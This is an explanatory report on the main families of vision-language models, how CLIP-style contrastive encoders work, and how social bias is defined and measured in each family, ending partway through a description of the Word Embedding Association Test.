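# Families of vision-language models and how to measure social bias in each: joint embedding, image-to-text, text-to-image and hybrid

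## What is a vision-language model, and how are these models sorted into families?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that relates images and text. Some score how well a caption fits a photograph, some answer written questions about a picture, and some produce a picture from a written description. They are used in image search, automatic captioning, chatbots that accept photographs, and image generators. Because they learn from pictures of people and from what others wrote about those pictures, they can pick up social stereotypes. How to measure these stereotypes depends largely on the model's design.

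Papers define "vision-language model" differently. *Argus-Unified* (2026), which proposes a compact model that both interprets and generates images, uses the term only for systems that understand images through text and cannot generate them. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also includes image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The broader definition is better for studying bias because models that generate images and models that interpret them often share components.

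### The basic parts

Vision-language models learn from image-text pairs, each consisting of a picture and words that describe or accompany it. The original CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million such pairs collected from the web. Most of these captions were not written for machine learning.

Nearly all current vision-language models use a transformer, a type of neural network that works on a sequence of units called tokens. For text, a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, using vocabularies of 32,000 and about 37,000 tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to images by cutting each image into square patches and treating each patch as a token. An image H pixels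 high and W pixels wide, cut into patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches gives 196.

The network then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. For a word piece, it looks up a learned list. For an image patch, it strings the pixel values together and multiplies them by a learned matrix. It also adds numbers that encode each token's position, because the transformer would otherwise have no information about word order or image layout.

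Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. From each embedding the network computes three further lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the key of every token (a dot product), divides each result by the square root of the key's length d, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. The weighted sum of the values then feeds into that token's new embedding. In matrix form:

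Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

After several layers, the embedding of a patch that shows a hand also reflects the patches around it. It can reflect words too, if they are in the same sequence.

An encoder turns an input into embeddings, and a decoder produces an output. A text decoder generates text autoregressively, which means it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, picks one as the next token, appends it and repeats. A mask stops each position from using later ones. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, reduces almost every vision-language model to three steps: encode the input, reason over the embeddings and decode an answer. The last step varies most, and in CLIP it is little more than a similarity calculation.

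That calculation is usually the cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. One can compute it for any two lists of equal length, but for an image and a text it means something only if training has made their embeddings comparable. Several disagreements about bias measurement come down to this condition.

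A loss function turns a model's errors into a single number, and training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to reduce this number. The standard losses contain no term for how the model treats social groups. If a pattern in how the captions describe men and women helps lower the loss, the model will tend to learn it.

### Four families

CLIP, the usual example of a joint-embedding model, has one encoder for images and another for text. It converts each image or text the user supplies into an embedding, and comparing an image's embedding with a text's gives a similarity score. The contrastive loss trains the encoders to place an image closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. CLIP can rank photographs for a query or pick the best-fitting label from a list the user provides, but it cannot generate text or images.

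LLaVA, an open model from 2023, belongs to the image-to-text family. It takes an image and a written prompt and writes text. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical design as a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained large language model, connected by a shallow adaptor that maps image tokens into the space of language tokens. A large language model is a transformer trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each correct next token, given the image and the text so far. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), the field moved from CLIP's two encoders through encoder-decoder designs and has gradually converged on this layout.

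Stable Diffusion is an example of a text-to-image model, which generates an image from a text prompt. Training adds noise ε to an image, and the network estimates that noise from the noisy image x and the prompt c. The loss is the squared error of this estimate, ‖ε − ε̂(x, c)‖². To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it over many steps.

Hybrid models combine features of two or more families. The two kinds are unified models, which both interpret and generate images, and mixed-objective models, which train on several losses at once. CM3Leon, a unified model that Bordes and colleagues describe, converts an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 and places them in one sequence with text tokens. It is trained to predict the next token, whether text or image. It can take in text, images or both, and can generate either. Chameleon, also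 a unified model, extends the same approach.

### Rival schemes, and one model under each of them

Bordes and colleagues sort vision-language models by training paradigm instead of these four families. Their classes are contrastive training, masking (the model fills in hidden words or image patches), generative training, and training on top of pretrained backbones such as an existing language model. They warn that the classes overlap. For example, they list FLAVA under masking and CoCa under generative models, but both also use a contrastive loss. The generative class also includes both CoCa, which writes captions, and Stable Diffusion, which produces images. This grouping is useful for deciding how to train a model but less so for measuring bias, because captions and images require entirely different measurement methods.

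Bavaresco and colleagues compared models with recordings of human brain activity and sorted them by how they combine the two modalities, into contrastive models, vision-language encoders and generative models. A vision-language encoder, such as VisualBERT or LXMERT, contains what other authors call a fusion encoder, a network that processes image and text together and produces one representation of the pair. The scheme doesn't include image generators. Fusion encoders fit this report's four families badly because they neither return separate comparable embeddings nor write free text. They are probably closest to the mixed-objective hybrids, since they also train on several losses at once. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides models by network layout into fusion encoders, dual-stream encoders like CLIP, and encoder-decoders.

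The simplest scheme sorts models only by their input and output. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the safety and trustworthiness of these models, uses just two classes, text-to-image and image-to-text. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024) sorts earlier bias studies into the same two classes. CLIP fits neither class because it doesn't generate text or images.

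Some papers divide the image-to-text family further. *DualEdit* (2025), a paper on correcting what a model has learned, sorts models by where visual information enters the language model. In token fusion, images enter as tokens at the input; in deep fusion, visual information enters the internal layers; in early projection fusion, the network processes continuous visual features before supplying them at the input. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) classifies models separately by how they combine the modalities and by how they represent images.

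BLIP-2, from Salesforce Research, shows how much these criteria differ. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) connected an image encoder to a large language model by training a comparatively small transformer of 188 million parameters, the Q-Former, in two stages. They froze the encoder and the language model, so training left their weights unchanged. The Q-Former uses 32 learned query vectors to extract information from the image encoder's output.

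1. With only the image encoder attached, the Q-Former trains on three losses together. A contrastive loss compares image and text embeddings, a matching loss rewards a correct yes-or-no judgement on whether a text belongs to an image, and a captioning loss rewards the correct text for an image.
2. A linear layer then passes the Q-Former's 32 output vectors to the frozen language model, in front of the text prompt. From here on the only loss is the one for generating text.

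BLIP-2 is trained in two stages. It is a mixed-objective hybrid with a usable image-text similarity score after the first stage, and an image-to-text model after the second. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports separate results for the two stages. This is the right practice because the name BLIP-2 covers two models with different outputs.

| Scheme | Criterion | Place of BLIP-2 |
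|---|---|---|
| Joint-embedding, image-to-text, text-to-image, hybrid | Input, output and what training makes comparable | Hybrid after stage one, image-to-text after stage two |
| Bordes and colleagues | Training paradigm | Pretrained backbones |
| Bavaresco and colleagues | How the modalities combine | Generative, by their definition |
| Lee and colleagues | Network layout | Encoder-decoder is the nearest fit |
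| Xu and colleagues | Input and output | Image-to-text |
| *DualEdit* | Where visual information enters the language model | Early projection fusion, by its definition |

These placements don't contradict one another, but the vocabulary is confusing, especially the word "unified". Li and colleagues list the original BLIP as a "unified transformer", and Vo discusses BLIP and BLIP-2 together under unified pretraining. In *Argus-Unified*, the word refers to models that both interpret and generate images, but BLIP-2 does not generate images.

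The four-family scheme is also untidy, because it sorts models partly by their inputs and outputs and partly by their training, and a model can change family halfway through training. The scheme is still useful because a model's family indicates which quantities a researcher can obtain from it and compare between social groups.

### What counts as social bias

Lee and colleagues define social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of text-only models, has a narrower definition, under which the differences in treatment or outcome must arise from historical and structural asymmetries of power. The two definitions can disagree about whether a given gap is a bias, but a measurement looks much the same under either. One picks a statistic M, computes it for groups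 G and G′, and checks whether

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. A workable definition is therefore this: social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or depicts social groups, measured against a stated standard.

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* criticises much research for assuming that some behaviour is desirable without stating the values behind that assumption. The standard needs to be stated because the choice of standard can reverse the verdict on whether a model is biased. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs of women, 20 of them doctors, and 100 photographs of men, 40 of them doctors, and a model labels every photograph correctly. The model fails demographic parity, which requires it to apply the label "doctor" equally often to both groups, because it applies the label to 20% of the women and 40% of the men. It passes equality of odds,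 which requires equal rates of correct and of false labels in both groups, because it makes no errors in either.

Studies of vision-language models use the word "bias" for at least three things. One is unequal accuracy, where the model makes more mistakes about one group than another. Lee and colleagues report an early audit in which CLIP was more likely to assign photographs of Black people to non-human categories. This kind of finding is the least disputable because the model's answers are compared with correct labels.

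A test for stereotyped association often has no correct answer. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) had CLIP retrieve photographs from a collection of faces for a list of harmful words, and for "terrorist" CLIP returned mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men. No face is a correct match for that word, so the standard is that the word should favour no group, and bias is measured as the departure from that standard.

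Skewed representation concerns who appears, and how often. Lee and colleagues reproduce a case in which Stable Diffusion drew only women for "nurse" and only men for "salesperson". Any single picture of a female nurse is unobjectionable, so the bias exists only across a set of images. Measuring it requires a reference distribution, such as equal shares or real-world shares, and researchers disagree about which to use. A generator that draws half of all nurses as men matches equal shares but not real-world shares. Xu and colleagues also score an opposite failure, which they call "overkill fairness", where a model sacrifices historical or factual accuracy for diversity.

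A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A captioning model might identify everyone's gender correctly and still describe women by their looks and men by their work. A result for one attribute also does not carry over to another. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* found that reducing a model's gender bias can significantly increase its racial bias.

Researchers also have to decide who belongs to which group. In text, words such as "she" mark the group, but a photograph shows only appearance, so an annotator or a classifier has to guess unless the people in it have described themselves. Lee and colleagues list studies that use between two and seven racial categories. Other researchers use skin tone instead, measured on the ten-point Monk scale or the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to estimate how skin responds to ultraviolet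 light. Two studies of "racial bias" may therefore measure somewhat different things even if they test the same model.

### Where to measure, and what access that takes

Surveys usually sort bias metrics for text-only models by whether they use embeddings, token probabilities or generated text, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) does the same. Bias can also be measured in the training data, and these four kinds of measurement differ sharply in the access they require.

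Researchers can look for bias in the training data, before a model is trained, by counting who appears in the pictures and examining what the captions say about them. In popular captioning datasets, according to Lee and colleagues, annotators mention gender more often when it clashes with a traditional role ("female surgeon"), and some wrote "man" under a picture of a woman with a surfboard. These measurements require the dataset itself, not just the model's weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, notes that even auditors who can see a model's weights, source code and training procedure typically cannot see its training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes access to such material as "outside-the-box", separate from access to the model itself.

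Internal representations are the embeddings inside the model. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025), for example, uses 220 photographs of faces and measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of faces and of phrases, without generating any text or images. Extracting embeddings normally requires access to the model's weights. Bavaresco and colleagues left proprietary models out of their review because such models do not let outsiders extract the representations of each layer. However, a developer can return embeddings on request, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* counts as grey-box access, or let auditors run any procedure on a model without being able to copy it.

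A model computes scores and probabilities one step before the finished output. A researcher might compare the probability that a language model gives to the same next word after "The man was known for" and after "The woman was known for". The most probable word can be identical in both cases while the probabilities differ, so comparing them can reveal a preference that the output doesn't show. The researcher doesn't need the model's weights, but the developer has to disclose the scores or probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats access to log-probabilities as a separate level of access.

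Finished outputs are the captions, answers, rankings and images that a user receives. Anyone who can query the system can collect them, a level of access called black-box access. As *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) observes, they are often all that can be measured in closed models, because probabilities and embeddings are hard to obtain. A person or another model has to judge each output, for example whether a caption is demeaning or a generated face looks female, and errors in that judgement affect the result.

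Measurements at the four points do not always agree, so one cannot simply measure wherever access is easiest. In one case of agreement, *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* traced examples of the stereotypes in CLIP's retrievals back to a large dataset used to train CLIP models. But *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) considers output-based metrics generally the most reliable and embedding-based metrics less so, because bias in embeddings does not always reach the generated text. That judgement comes from text-only models. Lee and colleagues report the same doubt, along with the counterargument that nobody can guarantee that bias in the embeddings won't reach the outputs. Outputs seem the better evidence for a decision about a particular product. When other developers will build a component into products not yet designed, there is no final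 output to test, and the embeddings are the natural place to look.

A model's family determines which points where bias can be measured exist, and its developer decides who can access them. CLIP's training directly shapes the distance between a face and a phrase in its shared space, so an embedding test on it is well defined. However, CLIP produces no captions or pictures to inspect, only scores and the rankings and labels that follow from them. An image-to-text model has token probabilities and finished text. It also has embeddings, but the loss for generating text gives no direct reason for the cosine between a face and a phrase to be meaningful. Stable Diffusion produces images, but Bordes and colleagues point out that diffusion models do not directly output the probability of an image given a prompt. Researchers can estimate a bound on that probability from the errors in noise prediction,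 but this takes hundreds or thousands of network evaluations per test image. A unified model produces both text and images, and each needs its own test.

These families overlap somewhat because their models share components. LLaVA contains CLIP's image encoder, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP embeddings. One version of BLIP-2 also contains CLIP's image encoder, and for each web image, BLIP-2's training kept the two candidate captions that a CLIP model ranked highest. An embedding test on CLIP is therefore relevant to all three models, though it measures only CLIP and not the full models.

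The benchmark by Xu and colleagues gives an early indication that the kinds of bias a model shows may depend on its family. In their tests, race and age biases were more pronounced than gender bias in text-to-image models, while gender bias appeared more strongly in image-to-text models. But they also tested the two groups differently, using 1,776 prompts for the image generators and 12,232 for the models that write text, so the contrast may come from the models, the tests, or both.

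## How does a joint-embedding model such as CLIP work?

Most bias measurements on a joint-embedding model start from the similarity score between an image and a text, so it matters what that score does and doesn't mean given how the model was trained. Most later joint-embedding models follow CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training).

Before adopting this design, OpenAI trained a network to predict the words of each caption, as Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words the caption contained, in any order. Training became another four times more efficient when the researchers gave the simpler network the easier task of matching captions to images. CLIP cannot write text because OpenAI chose the matching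 task to reduce the computing needed for training.

### From a picture and a caption to one number

CLIP processes a batch of N image-text pairs in five steps.

1. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained several versions, and the best one uses a vision transformer.
2. A text encoder, also a transformer, does the same for each caption. It accepts at most 76 tokens, and the embedding of the token that marks the end of the text represents the whole caption.
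3. The two lists can differ in length, so each encoder has a learned matrix that projects its list to a shared length, such as 512 or 768 numbers.
4. The model divides each list by its own length as a vector, so that every embedding has length 1. After this normalisation, the dot product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity.
5. The model computes the cosine of every image with every caption. The result is an N by N matrix with the N true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N mismatched pairs everywhere else.

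CLIP processes the image and the caption separately until step 5. A user can therefore embed a million photographs once, store the results and compare them with any text later, which a fusion encoder does not allow.

### The contrastive loss

Let xᵢ be the normalised embedding of image i, yⱼ that of caption j, and τ a positive number called the temperature. The image-to-text half of the loss is

L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

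The fraction is a softmax. It gives the probability that image i belongs with its own caption and not with another caption in the batch. The text-to-image half does the same along the columns of the matrix, so that images compete for a caption:

L(text→image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ/τ) ]

CLIP's loss is the average of the two halves, which is why papers call it symmetric.

The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the probabilities. Radford and colleagues let training adjust τ, starting from 0.07, and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because training otherwise became unstable. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP finished training at τ = 0.01, which puts the multiplier at its cap.

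Suppose a batch has three pairs, and every true pair has a cosine of 0.30 and every mismatched pair 0.20:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | Caption 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Image 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Image 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the correct caption for image 1 has a probability of e³/(e³ + 2e²) = 0.58. At 0.01, its probability is e³⁰/(e³⁰ + 2e²⁰), which is above 0.999. The loss falls from 0.55 to about 0.0001, even though the embeddings are unchanged.

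### Reading small differences in cosine

For two candidate captions, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference between their cosines with the image and τ is the temperature. At CLIP's final temperature, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a difference of 0.10 multiplies them by about 22,000. If a photograph has a cosine of 0.25 with "nurse" and 0.24 with "doctor", and these are the only options, CLIP assigns "nurse" a probability of 73%, although a researcher who looked only at the cosines might dismiss the difference as negligible.

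The probability also depends on the number of candidates. CLIP was trained with batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. In a batch of that size, with the same cosines of 0.30 for the correct caption and 0.20 for every other, the correct caption would get a probability of only 0.40, even at a temperature of 0.01. The probability measures how well a caption matches relative to the other candidates, not the chance that it is true.

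A cosine is meaningful only relative to the other cosines in the matrix. Adding 0.1 to every entry would leave every probability unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between entries. A cosine of 0.30 can therefore indicate an excellent match, and training does not require the cosines of true pairs to approach 1.

### 400 million pairs from the web

To build the training set, Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. They started the list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, then added common word pairs, article titles and entries from WordNet, a lexical database. They took up to 20,000 pairs per query, which roughly balances the subjects but not the people shown within each subject. If most web photographs with the word "nurse" show women, most of those in the sample will too.

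The loss can turn that imbalance into an association, because visible gender then helps the model pick out the right caption in a batch, even if no caption mentions gender. Radford and colleagues describe the pairs as unfiltered and uncurated, and acknowledge that CLIP models learn many social biases from them. OpenAI has not released the dataset, so outsiders cannot count who appears in it.

Training went through the dataset 32 times, or 12.8 billion images in all. The largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256 graphics processors.

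### Classification and retrieval use the same score

In zero-shot classification, CLIP sorts images into categories without labelled examples of those categories. The user writes one text per category. CLIP embeds the texts, computes the cosine between each text's embedding and the image's, divides the cosines by the temperature and applies the softmax. The best version reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, matching the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

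CLIP's accuracy depends on how the label texts are worded. The label "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and captions on the web are rarely single words. Writing "A photo of a" before each label raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates added another 3.5. A bias result from a single template may therefore partly reflect the template's wording.

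CLIP divides all of its probability among the labels the user lists, even if none of them fits the image. If the only labels are "thief" and "doctor", CLIP assigns one of them to every photograph of a person. Adding a label lowers the probability of every existing label but doesn't change the ratios between them. Radford and colleagues call the choice of categories "class design" and count it among the possible causes of bias.

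In retrieval, the user instead supplies a text, and the system ranks stored images by their cosine similarity to it. It can also rank texts for an image. Temperature doesn't change the ranking. Retrieval and classification can give different impressions of the same model, because retrieval compares images for a given text while classification compares labels for a given image. A photograph of a woman in a white coat might be the top result for "nurse" in a small collection, but CLIP might still label it "doctor" when those are the only two labels.

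CLIP cannot generate captions or images because it has no decoder to turn an embedding into text or pixels. It can only choose among the concepts it is given, which Radford and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest searching over many candidate descriptions of an image, but those descriptions would have to come from outside CLIP.

### SigLIP's pairwise loss

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, kept the two encoders and replaced the softmax. Their model, SigLIP, treats each cell of the matrix as a separate yes-or-no question about whether this image and this text belong together. The loss is

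L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + b) )

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatched one. The multiplier t does the work of 1/τ. The bias term b, which has nothing to do with social bias, is a learned offset that corrects for how rare true pairs are. It starts at −10 and t starts at 10, so a pair with a cosine of zero begins with a match probability of about 0.00005. In a batch of 32,768 the actual share of true pairs is 0.00003.

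With illustrative values of t = 100 and b = −25, a true pair from the three-pair example gets a match probability of 0.993 and a mismatched pair gets 0.007. These probabilities would be the same in a batch of any size. A SigLIP probability can therefore describe a single image and text, whereas a CLIP probability depends on the other candidates. *BiCLIP* (2026) points out that users typically still apply a softmax over the candidate labels when they classify with SigLIP, so this difference often disappears in practice. A bias study on SigLIP should therefore state whether it compares the pairwise probabilities or the softmax probabilities.

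Zhai and colleagues used the sigmoid loss mainly to improve efficiency. The softmax needs every similarity in a row or column to compute one probability, whereas the sigmoid loss can process the matrix in pieces. Four of Google's TPUv4 chips could hold a batch of 4,096 pairs with SigLIP, against 2,048 with a corresponding CLIP model. The sigmoid loss performed clearly better than the softmax with batches below about 16,000 pairs, but the advantage shrank as batches grew. SigLIP also builds its image embedding differently from CLIP. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes an extra attention layer, after the last transformer layer, that uses a learned token to pool the patches.

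### Encoders from 2025 and 2026

SigLIP 2, which Google DeepMind released in February 2025, adds several training tasks to the sigmoid loss. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) attached a text decoder during training and trained it to write captions and locate the objects they mention. For the last fifth of training, they added self-distillation and masked prediction. In self-distillation, the image encoder is given part of an image and trained to match the output that a slowly updated copy of itself produces from the whole image. In masked prediction, it is trained to match the copy's output for individual patches that are hidden from it. SigLIP 2 is therefore a mixed-objective model in its training, but the released version leaves out the decoder. Users get two encoders and a similarity score, so they can measure its bias the same way they measure CLIP's.

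The training data, WebLI, contains 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages, though 90% of the pairs in the training mixture come from English web pages. At the same model size and image resolution, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.3% for CLIP to 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2.

Tschannen and colleagues also filtered the data to reduce gender imbalances and associations between gender and occupation. They then measured how far the model departs from an even split when it associates random objects with "men" or "women". The departure fell from about 35.5 percentage points in one SigLIP model to 7.3 in the matching SigLIP 2 model. The two models also differ in their losses and language mix, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filters' effect.

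Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to CLIP with Meta's *Perception Encoder*, which they trained contrastively using a carefully tuned recipe. They found that the best features for tasks such as answering questions or estimating depth are in the network's intermediate layers rather than its final output. An association test on the final embedding could therefore miss information that another system takes from an earlier layer.

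In *TIPSv2*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked on matching words with individual image patches, not just whole images. They had noticed that the previous generation's largest model was much worse at this than a smaller model trained to imitate it. They largely fixed this by applying the patch-level loss to visible patches as well as hidden ones.

The newest of these encoders is Mistral's Clipstral, from November 2026. It handles video and long texts in many languages, but still uses CLIP's symmetric loss. *Clipstral* (2026) compares it with competing encoders using the same protocol. In the table, retrieval is the share of queries whose top-ranked result is correct, averaged over six image benchmarks and both directions (image-to-text and text-to-image).

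| Encoder | Parameters | Training losses | ImageNet | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (g) | 1.87 billion | Sigmoid, captioning, self-distillation, masked prediction | 84.0% | 73.4% |
| Perception Encoder (G) | 2.42 billion | Contrastive, with a masking term | 85.2% | 71.0% |
| TIPSv2 (g) | 1.53 billion | Contrastive, self-distillation, masked prediction | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Clipstral | 1.24 billion | Contrastive | 82.3% | 80.2% |

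Much of Clipstral's lead in retrieval comes from long captions, news photographs and a benchmark in 36 languages. On short English captions from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, TIPSv2 finds the right image more often than Clipstral (59.9% against 55.5%). No training loss is best on every benchmark, and data and language coverage seem to matter at least as much as the choice of loss.

The comparison also includes embedders such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which developers make by giving an image-to-text model further contrastive training. These use one network for both images and text, so they don't fit the usual description of the family, but their image and text embeddings can be compared and the same bias tests apply. They can also take an instruction with the input, and because it can change the embedding, a bias test has to keep the instruction fixed.

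All these encoders are poor at recognising small details. *Clipstral* introduces a test in which the wrong captions differ from the correct one only in a detail of a large photograph, such as the colour of distant statues. Every model scored within 10 points of chance, while people got 98.6% right, so a bias test that depends on a name badge in the corner of a picture would probably measure very little.

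SigLIP 2 is still commonly used as a component. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), its variants ranked first through ninth.

### The modality gap

Image embeddings occupy one region of the shared space and text embeddings another, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" do not end up side by side. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. Liang and colleagues measured it on 5,000 captioned photographs and found that the average image embedding was 0.82 away from the average text embedding, on a sphere with a radius of 1.

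They also report that two CLIP image embeddings have an average cosine of 0.47, and two text embeddings 0.51. If the same version of CLIP produced all three figures, an image and a randomly chosen caption have an average cosine of about 0.15, since 0.47 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.154 ≈ 0.82². By this measure, two unrelated photographs are typically far more similar than a photograph and an unrelated text. Image-image, text-text and image-text cosines are on different scales, so comparing one kind with another gives little information about bias.

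Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. A network with random weights squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, and different random weights produce different cones, even for identical data, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start in separate cones. They then shifted the trained image and text embeddings towards each other, recomputed the loss at each distance and concluded that contrastive training preserves a separation whose size depends on the temperature. This is consistent with the loss formula, which compares cosines only within a row or a column, so raising all of them equally does not in itself lower the loss.

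Later experiments suggest that the starting point alone does not explain the gap. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, began training without a gap, and one still emerged. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a gap even in an idealised simulation without the causes proposed earlier, and suggests the name "contrastive gap". Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, proved that a trainable temperature and bias term can drive SigLIP's loss to zero for a whole class of arrangements. They use this to explain the gap, since a model can apparently do its training task perfectly while images and texts remain apart.

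Schrodi and colleagues consider an imbalance of information the main cause. A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder cannot predict which details the caption will include. It therefore can't align images and captions perfectly, so training lowers the loss by spreading images and texts further apart. They tested this by varying how many attributes the captions named for the same synthetic pictures of digits, and by altering the captions of real photographs.

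Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) again attributes it to the loss and the starting weights acting together. Most of these accounts treat the contrastive loss as a cause, and the experiments that removed the initial separation are good evidence that the loss can produce a gap without any contribution from the starting weights. It is less clear how much the captions contribute.

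Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is harmful. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* links it to fragile predictions, such as CLIP switching between "dog" and "frog" when the caption template is reworded without changing its meaning. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found that the gap did no damage on image-only tasks and considers separate regions for images and text reasonable. Closing the gap after training has not reliably helped. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the few embedding dimensions that account for most of it, the gap closed but performance got worse.

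A bias test can avoid much of the effect of the gap between image and text embeddings by comparing differences between cosines. Let m and w be the unit-length embeddings of a photograph of a man and one of a woman, and let s and t be those of two words. The quantity (m·s − w·s) − (m·t − w·t) equals (m − w)·(s − t), so any component shared by all image embeddings or by all text embeddings cancels out. The cancellation is exact only if the embeddings aren't rescaled after being shifted. Liang and colleagues rescaled theirs to length 1 after each shift, and in their experiments changing the size of the gap altered CLIP's results on fairness tests.

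## How is social bias measured in a joint embedding space?

Researchers test joint-embedding models for social bias in three main ways, all based on cosines between embeddings. In an association test, they check whether images of one group are closer to certain concepts than images of another group are. In a retrieval test, they count how often each group appears among the top results for a query. In a zero-shot label test, they give the model a list of labels that includes harmful ones and count how often each group receives a harmful label.

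These tests take little compute because the model encodes images and texts separately. Many of them use FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 face photographs from Flickr labeled with apparent gender, race and age. Comparing all those faces with 374 captions takes 108,875 encoder runs, one for each image and each caption. A fusion encoder would have to process 40.6 million image-caption pairs. Once the embeddings are stored, a researcher can also reshuffle the groups thousands of times without running the model again.

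Because the image and text encoders are separate, a researcher can also examine each one alone, by comparing photographs only with photographs or words only with words. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) ranks the image encoder's attention heads, the attention calculations that run in parallel within each layer, by their sensitivity to demographic attributes, and checks the ranking by replacing a head's output with its average. A result for one encoder doesn't show how the whole model behaves, because the scores users rely on depend on both encoders.

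### From word embeddings to images

The association test comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures into paired categories as fast as they can. If they sort faster when "flower" is paired with "pleasant" than with "unpleasant", psychologists infer that they associate flowers with pleasantness.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) measured bias using the cosine similarity between word vectors instead of people's reaction times. They used their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on web text, and found a range of human biases. Some were harmless, such as the preference for flowers over insects. Others concerned race and gender, and some matched the actual distribution of men and women across careers.

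The test uses two target sets, X and Y, which usually represent social groups, and two attribute sets, A and B, which represent concepts such as career and family. It has four steps.

1. For each target item w, compute how much closer it lies to A than to B:

   s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

2. Add up these association scores for each group and take the difference:

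   S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

3. Divide the difference between the two group means by the standard deviation of all the scores. This gives the effect size:

   d = [mean of s(x, A, B) − mean of s(y, A, B)] / std of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

4. Split the target items into two equal groups in every possible way, and count how often a split gives a difference at least as large as the observed one:

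   p = Pr[ S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) ≥ S(X, Y, A, B) ]

The fourth step is a permutation test, and p is its one-sided p-value. Papers often print ">" instead of "≥". Taken literally, ">" gives p = 0 whenever the observed split is the most extreme one, but a finite set of images can't justify a p-value of 0.

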